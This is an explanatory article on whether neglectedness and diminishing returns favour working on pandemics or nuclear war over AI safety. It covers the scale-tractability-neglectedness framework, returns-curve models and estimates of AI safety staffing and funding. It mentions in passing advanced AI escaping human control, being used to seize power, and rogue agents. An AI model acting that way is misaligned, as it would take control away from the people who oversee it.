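# Neglectedness and diminishing returns as reasons to work on existential risks other than AI

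## What is the argument from neglectedness against moving everyone into AI safety?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. In recent years, a growing share of the people who want to lower such risks have chosen to work on AI. The argument from neglectedness is that so many people and so much money have gone into making advanced AI safe that the next person or dollar may do more good against nuclear war or engineered pandemics, even if AI is the greatest danger. Most of the debate takes place within effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their careers and donations, and among the foundations and research groups around it.

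### The main risks

Natural disasters such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcano could in principle end humanity, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Existential risk* points out. Most people in this debate worry more about human-made dangers, above all AI, pandemics and nuclear war.

Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding outputs they like, rather than writing the systems' behaviour line by line, so they cannot be sure what aims the training has produced. Systems much more capable than people could escape human control, or a small group could use obedient ones to seize power and keep it. AI safety is the technical, policy and advocacy work meant to prevent such catastrophes.

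Pandemics pose an existential risk mainly because people could engineer the pathogens. As the tools of biology get cheaper, more people will be able to make pathogens worse than any that nature has produced. In its guide *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours describes a bad case in which someone releases ten diseases at once, each as infectious as measles and as deadly as Ebola, and nobody shows symptoms for three months. Here, "catastrophic biosecurity" means work on the worst pandemics, as distinct from general public health.

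Nuclear war is the oldest of the three worries. In its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), 80,000 Hours made it part of the broader problem of conflict between great powers, because the organization most fears wars in which states might use nuclear weapons.

80,000 Hours repeats a standard comparison to explain why extinction gets so much more weight than other disasters. Suppose one nuclear war kills 99% of people and civilisation recovers, while another kills everybody. The second is about 1% worse if we count only the people alive today, but enormously worse if we also count the future generations who would never live.

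### How people rank the risks

The usual method of comparing problems uses three factors, which 80,000 Hours calls scale, solvability and neglectedness. Stakes and tractability are more convenient names for the first two. The foundation Coefficient Giving created the method, and 80,000 Hours developed it further with researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines the factors roughly as follows.

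- Stakes: how much good would come of solving the whole problem.
- Tractability: what share of the problem people could expect to solve by doubling the resources that go into it.
- Neglectedness: how few people and dollars the problem already gets.

Multiplying neglectedness, tractability and stakes gives the good that one more person does, which is what someone choosing a career wants to know. Neglectedness determines how much that person enlarges the field. One extra person enlarges a field of 100 by 1% and a field of 10,000 by 0.01%. Tractability converts that percentage into a share of the problem solved, and stakes convert the share into an amount of good.

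The resources a problem already receives matter because people tend to take the best opportunities first. *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, by 80,000 Hours, reports that in the 2000s, wider childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa could have saved a life for about $300 in today's money. Large organisations such as Gavi have since taken most of those opportunities, so although vaccination is no less valuable, the cheapest life-saving programmes still open to donors cost around $3,000 per life. As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours suggests that if one of two equally large problems gets ten times the resources of the other, progress on it will be roughly ten times harder.

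The method is crude, as its users know. A person can make almost any problem look promising by defining it narrowly, or by comparing the stakes of a broad problem with the budget of a small part of it. For example, it would be a mistake to compare the harm from all pandemics with the budgets of only the few groups that work on engineered ones. AI and biology also overlap, since someone who tries to stop terrorists from using an AI model to design a virus could count towards either field.

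80,000 Hours scores problems on a logarithmic scale, where two points stand for a tenfold difference. It is reasonably confident in a ranking only when two problems differ by at least four points, or a hundredfold, and it treats a gap of three points or less, about thirtyfold, as a close call. So if AI safety and biosecurity differ by five or ten times per extra person, in either direction, the three factors alone will not settle which is better to work on.

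### Marginal and average value

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the average value of work in a field with its marginal value. The average value is all the good done in the field divided by the number of people who did it. The marginal value is the good that one more person would add. When returns diminish, marginal value is lower than average value, and one field can have a higher average value than another but a lower marginal value.

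In an invented example, problem A is eight times as large as problem B, but ten times as many people already work on it. Doubling the workforce on either problem would solve another 5% of it.

| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Good from solving the whole problem (units) | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| People working on it now | 1,000 | 100 |
| Good done so far | 4,000 | 330 |
| Average good per person so far | 4.0 | 3.3 |
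| Further good from doubling the workforce | 400 | 50 |
| Further good per newcomer | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Other things being equal, a newcomer should join field B, even though field A has the bigger problem, the larger record of success and the higher average. In field B, 50 units shared among 100 newcomers is 0.5 units each, while in field A, 400 units shared among 1,000 is only 0.4 each. Field A's problem is eight times as large, but the field has ten times as many staff. If its problem were fifteen times as large, the newcomer should join field A instead.

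Field B's advantage does not last long, either. Once 25 people have joined it, doubling its workforce takes 125 newcomers, who again add 50 units, or 0.4 each, the same as in field A. From then on, the best split is for about eight of every nine newcomers to join field A. An argument of this kind can therefore be correct without implying that most people should change fields.

### The premises

Applied to AI, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

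1. Returns diminish: as a field grows, each further person or dollar in it tends to achieve less.
2. AI safety has grown much faster than work on the other existential risks, and is now large beside it.
3. The gap in stakes between AI and the other risks is not wide enough to cancel the gap in resources.
4. So some of the next people and dollars would do more good outside AI safety.

In theory, returns diminish because people who can tell good projects from bad ones will start with the good ones. Whether this happens in practice is an empirical question, and in some fields it may not. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that returns may increase while fewer than about 100 people are working on a problem. In a field that small, one new person might achieve little, while a group of twenty might achieve a great deal. Some areas of work on non-AI risks may be small enough for this to apply.

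People who watch AI safety agree that the field is growing. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, reported a big increase in the number of people working in it in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (2024). Some were new to this kind of work, and others had moved from other causes. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay critical of the shift, likens it to a tidal wave. When someone moves from biosecurity to AI safety, AI safety becomes more crowded and biosecurity becomes more neglected.

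But a field can double every year and still be tiny, so growth alone is weak evidence that it is no longer neglected. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (2026), Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from advanced AI, and she still calls those risks severely neglected. She compares AI safety with environmental protection and public health, where single organisations employ as many people or more. Somebody choosing between AI safety and nuclear security needs to compare the number of people working on each.

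The claim about stakes is the hardest to check because it depends in part on how likely each catastrophe is, and informed people differ widely on that. Qureshi cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster from advanced AI. She also reports a 2022 forecasting tournament in which specialists in AI put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% on average. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, put it at 0.38%. The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of eight, as much as the stakes differ between the two fields in the table. Qureshi expects that both groups would give higher figures today, given how fast AI has advanced since 2022.

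How much each risk matters also depends on a person's values. Someone who cares mostly about people alive now will compare expected deaths, so a war that kills half of humanity counts for a great deal. Someone who cares mostly about the far future will give little weight to most disasters from which humanity recovers. Better data could bring their probability estimates closer, but it would not make them agree on which risks matter most.

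The argument also depends on some unstated assumptions. Tractability has to be similar across the fields, or at least not so much lower outside AI that it cancels the gain. The person choosing has to be about equally good at either kind of work. And the smaller field needs jobs, managers and projects for the people who arrive.

Neglectedness was part of the original case for AI safety, when few people took the subject seriously. In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared fear of an AI takeover to worry about overpopulation on Mars. 80,000 Hours now acknowledges that AI risks have become less neglected, and asks whether a stranger, less crowded field might now be where AI safety was then.

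Funders have begun to reason along the same lines. In *A call for biosecurity fieldbuilding*, Abbey, who works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds training and recruitment, wrote that biosecurity is now probably neglected relative to AI safety on the margin, and invited groups that train people for AI safety to add programmes on pandemics. The philosopher William MacAskill, another co-founder of 80,000 Hours, also wants people and money spread more widely. But most of the new causes he lists in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) also concern AI, such as the welfare of AI systems and the danger that a few people use AI to stage a coup. His essay is good evidence that the general form of the argument persuades people, but it lends much less support to nuclear security or biosecurity in particular.

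### What follows and what does not

The argument supports the claim that some people who could work on AI safety should work on something else, but not the claim that AI isn't the largest existential risk. In the table, problem A is always eight times as large as problem B, yet the next newcomer should still join field B. In *Ajeya's quick takes* (2025), Ajeya Cotra, who has long studied AI risk, considers AI the much more important risk but still thinks that a number of generalists should leave it for biosecurity.

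To answer the argument, someone must therefore show that AI is so much more dangerous than the other risks, or work on it so much more productive, that its lead outweighs the difference in crowding. Showing only that AI is the biggest danger is not enough. The argument also does not imply that AI safety has too many people in absolute terms, since every field in the comparison may be far too small. 80,000 Hours ranks loss of control over AI at the top of its list, in a near tie with AI-enabled concentration of power and engineered pandemics, but it does not want everyone to work on the top problem. It would rather see a person take an excellent opening on a second-tier issue than a mediocre one on a first-tier issue.

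Some people make a more radical claim, that advanced AI will make work on everything else pointless. Some of them expect well-behaved AI to solve the other problems. Others expect badly behaved AI to kill everyone first, or expect so much upheaval that no plan made today will survive it. If any of them were right, it would hardly matter how few people worked on pandemics, because an extra person would achieve next to nothing. The argument from neglectedness therefore depends on work on other risks keeping a good part of its value in a world with advanced AI. That is plausible for pandemics, which AI may well make more likely before it makes them easier to stop. But it isn't enough to prove the argument, because even if biosecurity work kept all of its present value, one more person might still do more good in AI safety.

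## How does the value of extra work fall as a field grows?

A field's returns curve shows how the total good it does depends on the resources in it. The marginal value of extra resources is the slope of that curve at the field's current size. Newcomers to a field that has grown tenfold add very little if the curve flattens quickly, but as much as the first arrivals did if it is a straight line.

### The formula

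Written as ratios, the three factors that 80,000 Hours multiplies are:

- Stakes: good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- Tractability: share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources
- Neglectedness: proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels the share of the problem solved and the proportional increase in resources, leaving the good done per extra dollar. The same calculation works for people. In the invented field A, a newcomer adds 8,000 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.4 units.

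Since the units cancel for any problem whatever, the formula is true by definition. As *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) points out, it needs no assumptions, and for the same reason it can't tell anybody how fast marginal value falls. To see why, write f(R) for the share of the problem that R resources solve, and f′(R) for the slope of that curve. Marginal value is S × f′(R). Multiplying and dividing by R gives

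S × [R × f′(R)] × 1/R

The term in brackets is tractability as 80,000 Hours defines it, and 1/R is neglectedness. The 1/R is needed only because this definition of tractability uses a proportional increase in resources, which 1/R converts back into dollars.

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* (2022) gives the example of clearing a heap of rubbish from a backyard, which takes 100 truckloads at $100 each. If $1,000 has already been spent, doubling the budget removes another 10% of the heap. If $4,000 has been spent, doubling it removes another 40%. Tractability is four times higher in the second case and neglectedness is four times lower, so an extra $100 removes 1% of the heap regardless of how neglected it is. Neglectedness is a guide to marginal value only if tractability stays roughly constant as the field grows, which is an empirical claim.

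Researchers at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, instead define tractability as the share of the problem that one more dollar would solve, so stakes times tractability already gives the marginal value. Neglectedness becomes one of several influences on tractability, along with political opposition, the incentives to solve the problem and how much coordination a solution needs. They first compare problems by the ratio of stakes to current resources, then judge whether the other influences are strong enough to reverse the ranking. Within climate change, for example, nuclear power is much more neglected than renewables, but it is arguably less popular at any level of funding.

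This version is more coherent, but its scores no longer combine into a total, and an analyst has to judge how hard a problem is while ignoring how crowded it is. Defenders of the 80,000 Hours version also find it easier to guess what twice as many AI safety researchers would achieve than what another $100 would. With either definition, people still need to know the shape of the returns curve.

### The case for logarithmic returns

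The usual assumption is that returns are logarithmic, meaning that every doubling of resources does the same amount of good. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2014, began with a single problem of unknown difficulty. In his model, people solve the problem when their total spending reaches some threshold, and achieve nothing before that. If they have little idea even of the threshold's order of magnitude, they can treat every order of magnitude in the plausible range as equally likely. Their chance of success by the time they have spent z is then

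ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

where x and y are the lowest and highest plausible difficulties and ln is the natural logarithm.

If the plausible range runs from $1 million to $1 billion, each doubling of spending adds about ten percentage points to the chance of success. The first doubling, from $1 million to $2 million, costs $1 million, while the last, from $500 million to $1 billion, costs $500 million. On average, a dollar in the last doubling therefore adds one five-hundredth as much to the chance of success as a dollar in the first.

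People who arrive late also know that the earlier money failed, which rules out the easy versions of the problem and makes each remaining version more likely. In this example, the next doubling has a 10% chance of success at the start, 15% after $10 million has been spent without success, and 30% after $100 million. Between those last two points, the value of a dollar falls fivefold instead of tenfold. This assumes everyone stays sure that $1 billion would be enough. If repeated failure suggests that the problem may be impossible, the chance of success rises less with each failure, or doesn't rise at all.

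A field usually contains many problems, and Cotton-Barratt argued in *Areas of endeavour* that its returns can be logarithmic even in hindsight, when no uncertainty remains. He assumed that the problems' difficulties are spread over several orders of magnitude, that easy problems are about as valuable as hard ones, and that no single discovery is far more valuable than the rest. Suppose ten problems cost $10,000 each, ten cost $100,000 each and ten cost $1 million each. People who solve the cheapest first spend $100,000 on the first ten, $1 million on the next ten and $10 million on the last ten, and get about the same benefit from each group.

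Researchers don't know which problems are easiest, so Cotton-Barratt also considered people who know nothing about the problems and work on all of them at once. One test used 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. When total resources rose from 1,000 to 2,000 units, marginal value fell by a factor of about 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would have halved it. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9. He suspected that the difference from logarithmic returns was mostly an artefact, because researchers in his model run out of problems, while real fields tend to find new ones.

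The assumption that easy problems are as valuable as hard ones is more doubtful. Cotton-Barratt accepted that the simplest breakthroughs sometimes bring the biggest benefits. When they do, people who start with the easy problems also solve the most valuable ones first, so returns fall faster than logarithmically.

In *Part 4: The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) found support for logarithmic returns in data on drug approvals, experience curves (the fall in an industry's costs as it produces more) and the history of research. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* adds that mathematicians have proved a roughly constant percentage of open conjectures each year, while the number of mathematicians grew roughly exponentially. Nobody can count how much existential risk a field has removed the way they can count approved drugs or proved conjectures, so the case for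 logarithmic returns in AI safety and biosecurity is mainly theoretical.

The curve also gives impossible results at both ends. As R approaches zero, 1/R goes to infinity, so the formula makes the first dollar infinitely valuable. As R grows, the logarithm rises without limit, although nobody can solve more than 100% of a problem. If every doubling of a field solved 5% of the problem, twenty doublings, from one person to about a million, would solve all of it.

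Even unlimited work may not solve 100% of a problem. In *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (2025), a guide to errors in rough calculations with the three factors, Lizka doubts that any amount of technical research on AI alignment could bring the risk from rogue AI agents down to about zero. If that doubt is right, counting all of that risk as preventable by alignment research will overstate the value of further work on it.

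What R includes also matters. In Cotton-Barratt's models, R is everything people have ever put into a problem, but 80,000 Hours scores neglectedness by annual spending and current staff. Suppose two fields each spend $100 million a year. One has doubled its spending every year and has spent about $200 million in all, while the other has spent the same amount every year for fifty years, or $5 billion. They are equally neglected by annual spending, but by total spending the older field is 25 times as crowded. Total spending is the better measure when work lasts, as a mathematical proof does, and annual spending is better when work has to be repeated, as weapons inspections do. The choice could matter a great deal when comparing AI safety, most of whose growth is recent, with nuclear security, which is decades old.

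### Curvature

Returns need not be exactly logarithmic. A more general formula is

marginal value = S × T × R^(−η)

where the curvature η determines how fast marginal value falls as resources grow. T still describes how easy the problem is, but only when η = 1 is it also the fixed share that each doubling solves. The table gives the effect of a tenfold growth in the field.

| Curvature (η) | Value of the next dollar, compared with before | Good done by the next doubling, compared with before |
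|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 10 times as much |
| 0.5 | 32% | 3.2 times as much |
| 1 | 10% | The same |
| 2 | 1% | A tenth as much |

The rubbish heap has a curvature of 0, so extra work on it is worth the same however much has already been done. After a field grows a hundredfold, extra work is worth a tenth as much as it was at the start if the curvature is 0.5, and a ten-thousandth as much if it is 2.

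*Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* shows where such numbers could come from. Suppose donors rank every opportunity by the good it does per dollar and fund the best ones first. η then depends on how much more they can spend as they lower their standards. If accepting opportunities a tenth as good lets them spend ten times as much, η is 1. If it lets them spend a hundred times as much, η is 0.5, because there are many fairly good opportunities to fund before quality drops far. If it lets them spend only about three times as much, η is 2.

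In a comment on that post, Cotton-Barratt guessed that its model suits areas with very many slightly useful ways to spend money, but he was still drawn to his own model for research breakthroughs. The post's author replied that both models give η = 1 in Cotton-Barratt's example.

According to the same post, Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy) used η = 0.375 in 2021 to model the returns to money for GiveWell, a charity evaluator that works mostly on global health. At that value, a tenfold increase in funding leaves the next dollar with 42% of its former value. In its grantmaking generally, Coefficient Giving tends to assume logarithmic returns by default. The GiveWell value is poor evidence about research on AI or pandemics, because GiveWell funds things like malaria nets, which millions of people still need. The logarithmic default is also weak evidence, because it is assumed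 rather than measured.

The choice of η determines how much higher a field's stakes must be to offset its greater resources. If one field has ten times the resources of another, extra work in the two is equally valuable when the better-resourced field's stakes are 2.4 times as high for η = 0.375, ten times as high for η = 1, and a hundred times as high for η = 2.

How steeply returns diminish also depends on how quickly the resources arrive. *Concave and convex altruism* notes that doubling a project's funding usually less than doubles its output if the staff stays the same, but may come close to doubling it once the project has hired more people. So if a field gets money faster than it can hire, its returns will diminish more steeply for a while.

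All these curves are smooth. Fundraisers often think instead of a funding gap, as if a group could use money up to some amount and no further. Max Dalton and Cotton-Barratt argued against this in 2017. Their objection, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *Room for more funding*, was that a funding gap is generally a less clear or accurate model than a curve relating impact to funding.

### When returns rise

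Sometimes an extra person achieves more because others are already there. This can happen for several reasons.

Some projects have a minimum size. *Concave and convex altruism* gives the example of a zoo, which would rather have a whole lion or a whole zebra than half of each. A laboratory with equipment but no technicians has much the same problem.

Politics has thresholds too. A campaign that raises its share of the votes in a legislature from 49% to 51% may go from getting nothing to getting a law. For this reason, Antonin Broi's *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* criticises effective altruists for assuming that returns diminish and that easy gains are available. He thinks this assumption leads them to neglect large institutions.

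Early work can also make later work easier, for example when the first people in a field build datasets, train students and win the trust of officials. Donny Feng gives the example of solar power, where investment lowers costs and encourages people to build the grids and storage that make further panels more useful. Investors put a record $386 billion into renewable energy in the first half of 2025, yet solar supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity. Feng concludes that avoiding solar because it is crowded may be a mistake.

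Cotton-Barratt also cites experience curves like solar's as evidence for logarithmic returns. Each doubling of an industry's total output typically cuts its costs by about the same percentage, so the millionth panel does far less to lower the price than the thousandth did. But a dollar also buys more panels as they get cheaper, so whether returns to solar rise or fall depends partly on whether the donor is paying for cheaper technology or for electricity.

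If returns rise at first and fall later, the curve is S-shaped. With people along the bottom of the graph and total good up the side, it starts almost flat, bends upwards until it is steepest somewhere in the middle, and then flattens out. These invented numbers follow such a curve:

| People joining | Good they add (units) | Good per person joining | Average per person so far |
|---|---|---|---|
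| First 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Next 10 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Next 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Next 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Next 80 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.6 |

Neglect is a disadvantage while the curve is still getting steeper, which here means up to about 20 people. A newcomer who can add 0.6 units in some larger field should not join this one alone while it is empty, because the first ten people add only 0.2 each. But forty such people should join if they arrive together, because they will average a full unit each. In a field this small, the right choice for one person depends on what the others do. *Concave and convex altruism* describes ten people choosing among ten identical projects of this kind. They don't mind which project they pick, as long as they all pick the same one.

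How common this is depends on whether people know where the threshold lies. If a law needs some number of advocates but nobody knows how many, Cotton-Barratt's model of a single problem applies. The actual benefit jumps at the threshold, but the expected benefit rises smoothly and can show diminishing returns from an early stage. Dalton argued on similar grounds that true returns often rise over some stretch while expected returns generally fall, and *On increasing and decreasing (marginal) returns* works through his point for a single organization's budget.

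This defence fails if people know that the threshold is high. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* gives the example of the Covid vaccine. When the virus appeared, nobody had yet spent anything on a vaccine, but everyone could see that increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million would not get doses to billions of people, while increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion might. If returns were logarithmic from the first dollar, both doublings would produce equal progress.

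80,000 Hours thinks that increasing returns are more common inside organisations than across whole problem areas, and isn't sure they occur even in very small fields. The first person to look into an untouched problem may achieve little directly but still find out whether it can be solved, which is valuable to anyone who might work on it later. That is a good reason for someone to investigate, but it doesn't imply that their work will lower the risk much.

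### Dividing people between fields

When returns diminish, a community does best by dividing its people among fields. Emily Oehlsen (2024) describes equalising marginal returns as the principle behind Open Philanthropy's grants in global health and wellbeing. As long as the last dollar does more good in one area than in another, moving money to the first area increases the total good done.

Under logarithmic returns, marginal value in each field is S × T ÷ R. It is equal across fields when

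R_A ÷ R_B = (S_A × T_A) ÷ (S_B × T_B)

so each field should get resources in proportion to its stakes times its tractability. Fields A and B are equally tractable and their stakes are eight to one. Of the 1,100 people in them, the best split puts about 978 in A and 122 in B. The highest-stakes field gets most of the people, but it does not get all of them.

The actual split was 1,000 and 100, so 22 people should move from field A to field B. They would add about 1.5 units in all, less than three extra people would add in field A. If field B had only ten people, 112 should move, and they would add about 118 units, as much as 250 extra people would add in field A. A community therefore loses much more by leaving a field almost empty than by getting the split slightly wrong.

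*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* opens with two people discussing a cause that has 300 times the scale of another but may be only a hundredth as tractable. Its scale times tractability would then be three times as large, so it should get three-quarters of the resources. The post argues that tractability probably doesn't often differ so much. If doubling the resources for a typical problem gives a 10% chance of solving it, a problem a tenth as tractable would need about ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase, for the same chance. Few problems that people seriously consider are that hard, or so easy that one doubling would solve them.

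For other curvatures, each field's share is proportional to (S × T)^(1/η). If S × T is still eight times as large in A as in B and η is the same in both fields, B should get 17 of the 1,100 people when η is 0.5, 122 when it is 1 and 287 when it is 2. When η is 0, B should get nobody. With η at 1, doubling B's stakes would raise its share from 122 to 220. A community's guess about curvature therefore matters at least as much as its estimate of each risk's size, and a community that argues only about size could still get the split badly wrong.

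The shares apply to everybody who works on the problem, including people outside the community. Suppose that η is 1, governments already pay for 150 people in field B, and a community decides where the other 950 go. B's share of all 1,100 people is about 122, which it already exceeds, so all 950 should go to field A. If the community applied the shares only to its own members, it would send about 106 of them to B.

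The proportional rule also fails where returns rise at first. If field B's share is 17 people but a team needs 40 to achieve much, the community should compare having a team of 40 with having no team.

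## How much money and how many people does AI safety now have?

About 1,100 people worked on AI safety in September 2025, according to the most detailed headcount, and the main funders expect to commit about $1.85 billion to it in 2026. Both figures leave out much of the work inside AI companies. Grants have more than tripled in a year and the workforce almost certainly hasn't, so how crowded the field looks depends on which figure is used.

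### People

Stephen McAleese estimated in 2022 that about 400 people worked on AI safety. His newer total, in *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, is 1,100. These are full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people working half-time count as one. Technical staff do things like testing models for dangerous abilities and studying what happens inside them. Non-technical staff work on policy, governance and advocacy.

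For the 2025 count, McAleese used an AI research tool to find organisations, then looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. He guessed the number of FTEs at each one and, for broader organisations, the share of staff who worked on AI safety. He found 67 active technical organisations and 49 non-technical ones.

| | FTEs in 2022 | FTEs in 2025 | Yearly growth between the two counts | Yearly growth from his fitted trends |
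|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% | 21% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 71% | About 30% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% | |

Comparing McAleese's 2022 and 2025 counts probably overstates growth, because some of the organisations he added in 2025 already existed in 2022. His fitted trends probably understate it, because he assumed that every organisation had always had its present staff. That assumption puts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it started, and early figures that are too high make later growth look slower than it was. The two methods give similar growth rates for technical work, but their rates for policy and advocacy differ so much that the true rate is very uncertain.

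Several readers told McAleese that his estimate of 1,100 people was too low. He had counted people at organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety, so he missed academics who do similar research under another name. He suspects that safety work has grown faster in universities than in the new non-profits. He also missed many Chinese groups. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, while McAleese had counted 10. Another reader noticed that he kept revising his figures for past years upwards. If that pattern continues, the true total for 2025 would be 50% to 100% higher, or 1,650 to 2,200 people.

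McAleese also overcounted in places. For example, McAleese listed 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of them dealt with risks from very advanced AI. The omissions probably matter more. A total of about 2,000 would also be closer to Qureshi's estimate that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks.

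If McAleese's fitted trends have continued, the field would have grown from his figure of 1,100 people to about 1,450 by December 2026. Recent hiring looks faster than that. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the training organisation BlueDot Impact grew from 6 to 20 people in six months and plans to reach about 50 within a year. AI safety fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026. If only a fifth of them found full-time work in the field, it would gain 400 to 500 people, compared with about 280 a year on the fitted trends.

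### Grants

Manifund, an online platform for charitable funding, keeps a running list of the main AI safety funders. These are its figures on 1 November 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 |
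| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Some of this money is counted twice. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot, which makes its own grants. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient's grants, is also giving $29 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Even if all of that $29 million were a duplicate, along with everything given by BlueDot, Manifund and Lightcone Commons (a new fund that Moskovitz also supports), removing the duplicates would lower the 2026 total by only about 5%. Future totals could contain more double counting. For example, the alignment research group Resolution plans to pass on a little of its $160 million from Coefficient to other researchers, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

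Bad estimates could matter more than double counting. Manifund has lowered its forecast for Longview from $350 million to $200 million. Its total hardly changed, but only because it added Astralis and raised its figures for several other funders. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is an extrapolation. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. By November it had not published a list of these grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's row is also a little too high, since *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* attributes only 86% of that year's money to AI.

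More than half of the expected total comes from Coefficient Giving. Manifund based its $1 billion figure for Coefficient on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) by Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI grants at the foundation. He expected about that much from its main donors in 2026, plus money from other donors whom Coefficient advises. An earlier Coefficient job advert gave the same figure for AI and biosecurity combined. By September the foundation expected to give more. Its article *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $168 million for AI safety in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion on track for 2026, with biosecurity listed separately. Coefficient committed $352 million of the 2026 amount in August.

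These figures are hard to reconcile with Coefficient's total giving. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Ben Smith's 2026 interview with chief executive Alexander Berger, reports that Coefficient would give about $2 billion in 2026. Roughly half of that is for global health charities recommended by GiveWell, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. If AI safety received the other half, nothing would remain for biosecurity, farm animals or any other cause.

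The most likely explanation is that some of these sums are promises and others are grants already made. Reid (2026) reports in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that by 30 November Coefficient had made about $373 million of grants from the $1 billion it promised for 2026. Many of its AI grants also cover more than one year. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years, and the research group Epoch AI $68 million over three.

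$1 billion is a credible figure for Coefficient's commitments to AI safety in 2026, but AI safety groups will not spend that much of Coefficient's money that year. If the recipients of all the grants in Manifund's table spent half of each grant in the year it was made and half in the next, they would spend about $1.2 billion in 2026.

Coefficient's published list of grants, by contrast, shows only about $287 million from its two relevant funds for 2026 so far, less than their total for 2025. The list leaves out the $160 million for Resolution and the latest grant to Redwood. Anyone who relied on it could conclude that AI safety funding had fallen.

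Manifund's table omits the computing power, worth $250 million over five years, that NVIDIA has promised British researchers for work on the safety and security of AI agents. It also omits election spending. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported on its growth in October.

Most of this money is very recent. Trace, a grants database that Manifund launched in August, had recorded $2.8 billion of AI safety funding given since 2003, according to *Announcing Trace*. By November, the total had reached $3.5 billion. The commitments expected for 2026 alone equal more than half of that. AI safety therefore looks much more crowded when measured by annual giving than by total funding to date.

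AI safety also looks more crowded when measured by money than by people. Expected grants in 2026 are 3.3 times those of 2025, while the workforce may have grown by about 30%. If returns are logarithmic, the next dollar is worth 31% of what it was a year ago, and the next person about 77%. The workforce has grown less partly because groups will use many of the new grants to hire people in 2027 and 2028, and partly because Coefficient is encouraging the groups it funds to pay higher salaries and buy more computing power, so each researcher costs more. Someone choosing a career should therefore give more weight to the headcount, and a donor to the money.

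AI safety funding could also shrink. Austin Chen (2026) suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that even the older donors hold much of their wealth in AI. If so, a crash in the value of AI companies would reduce both these donors' giving and the expected donations from the companies' staff.

### Governments

Governments spend most of their AI safety money on their own staff and computing, so little of it appears in grant lists. McAleese counted 75 people at the UK AI Security Institute, 50 at the EU AI Office and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, together about an eighth of his total. Berger told Smith that government institutes have struggled to keep staff.

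Grants in 2025 came to about $500,000 for each person in McAleese's count. At that rate, the three government bodies would cost around $70 million a year. The real cost is probably higher, because McAleese tended to undercount and testing large models takes a lot of computing power.

Governments also pay for some outside research. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on topics such as understanding and controlling AI systems. The UK institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million. Some of that money comes from companies and charities rather than government, as the fund's backers include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

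### AI companies

McAleese estimated that about 110 people worked on AI safety at the companies that build the leading models: 40 at Anthropic, 40 at Google DeepMind, 25 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. The Google DeepMind and OpenAI figures include governance staff. These are probably the least reliable numbers in his count, because he based them partly on the companies' research agendas and publications, which contain little information about undisclosed safety work. One reader thought that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people, and another was surprised by how few he listed at Anthropic.

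Even an AI company's own managers would struggle to say exactly how much money and how many people it devotes to safety. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. Security staff protect trade secrets, but they also make it harder for criminals or foreign governments to steal a dangerous model. Many researchers split their time between safety and other work. Computing power may cost more than salaries, and a company can use the same chips for safety research and for serving customers.

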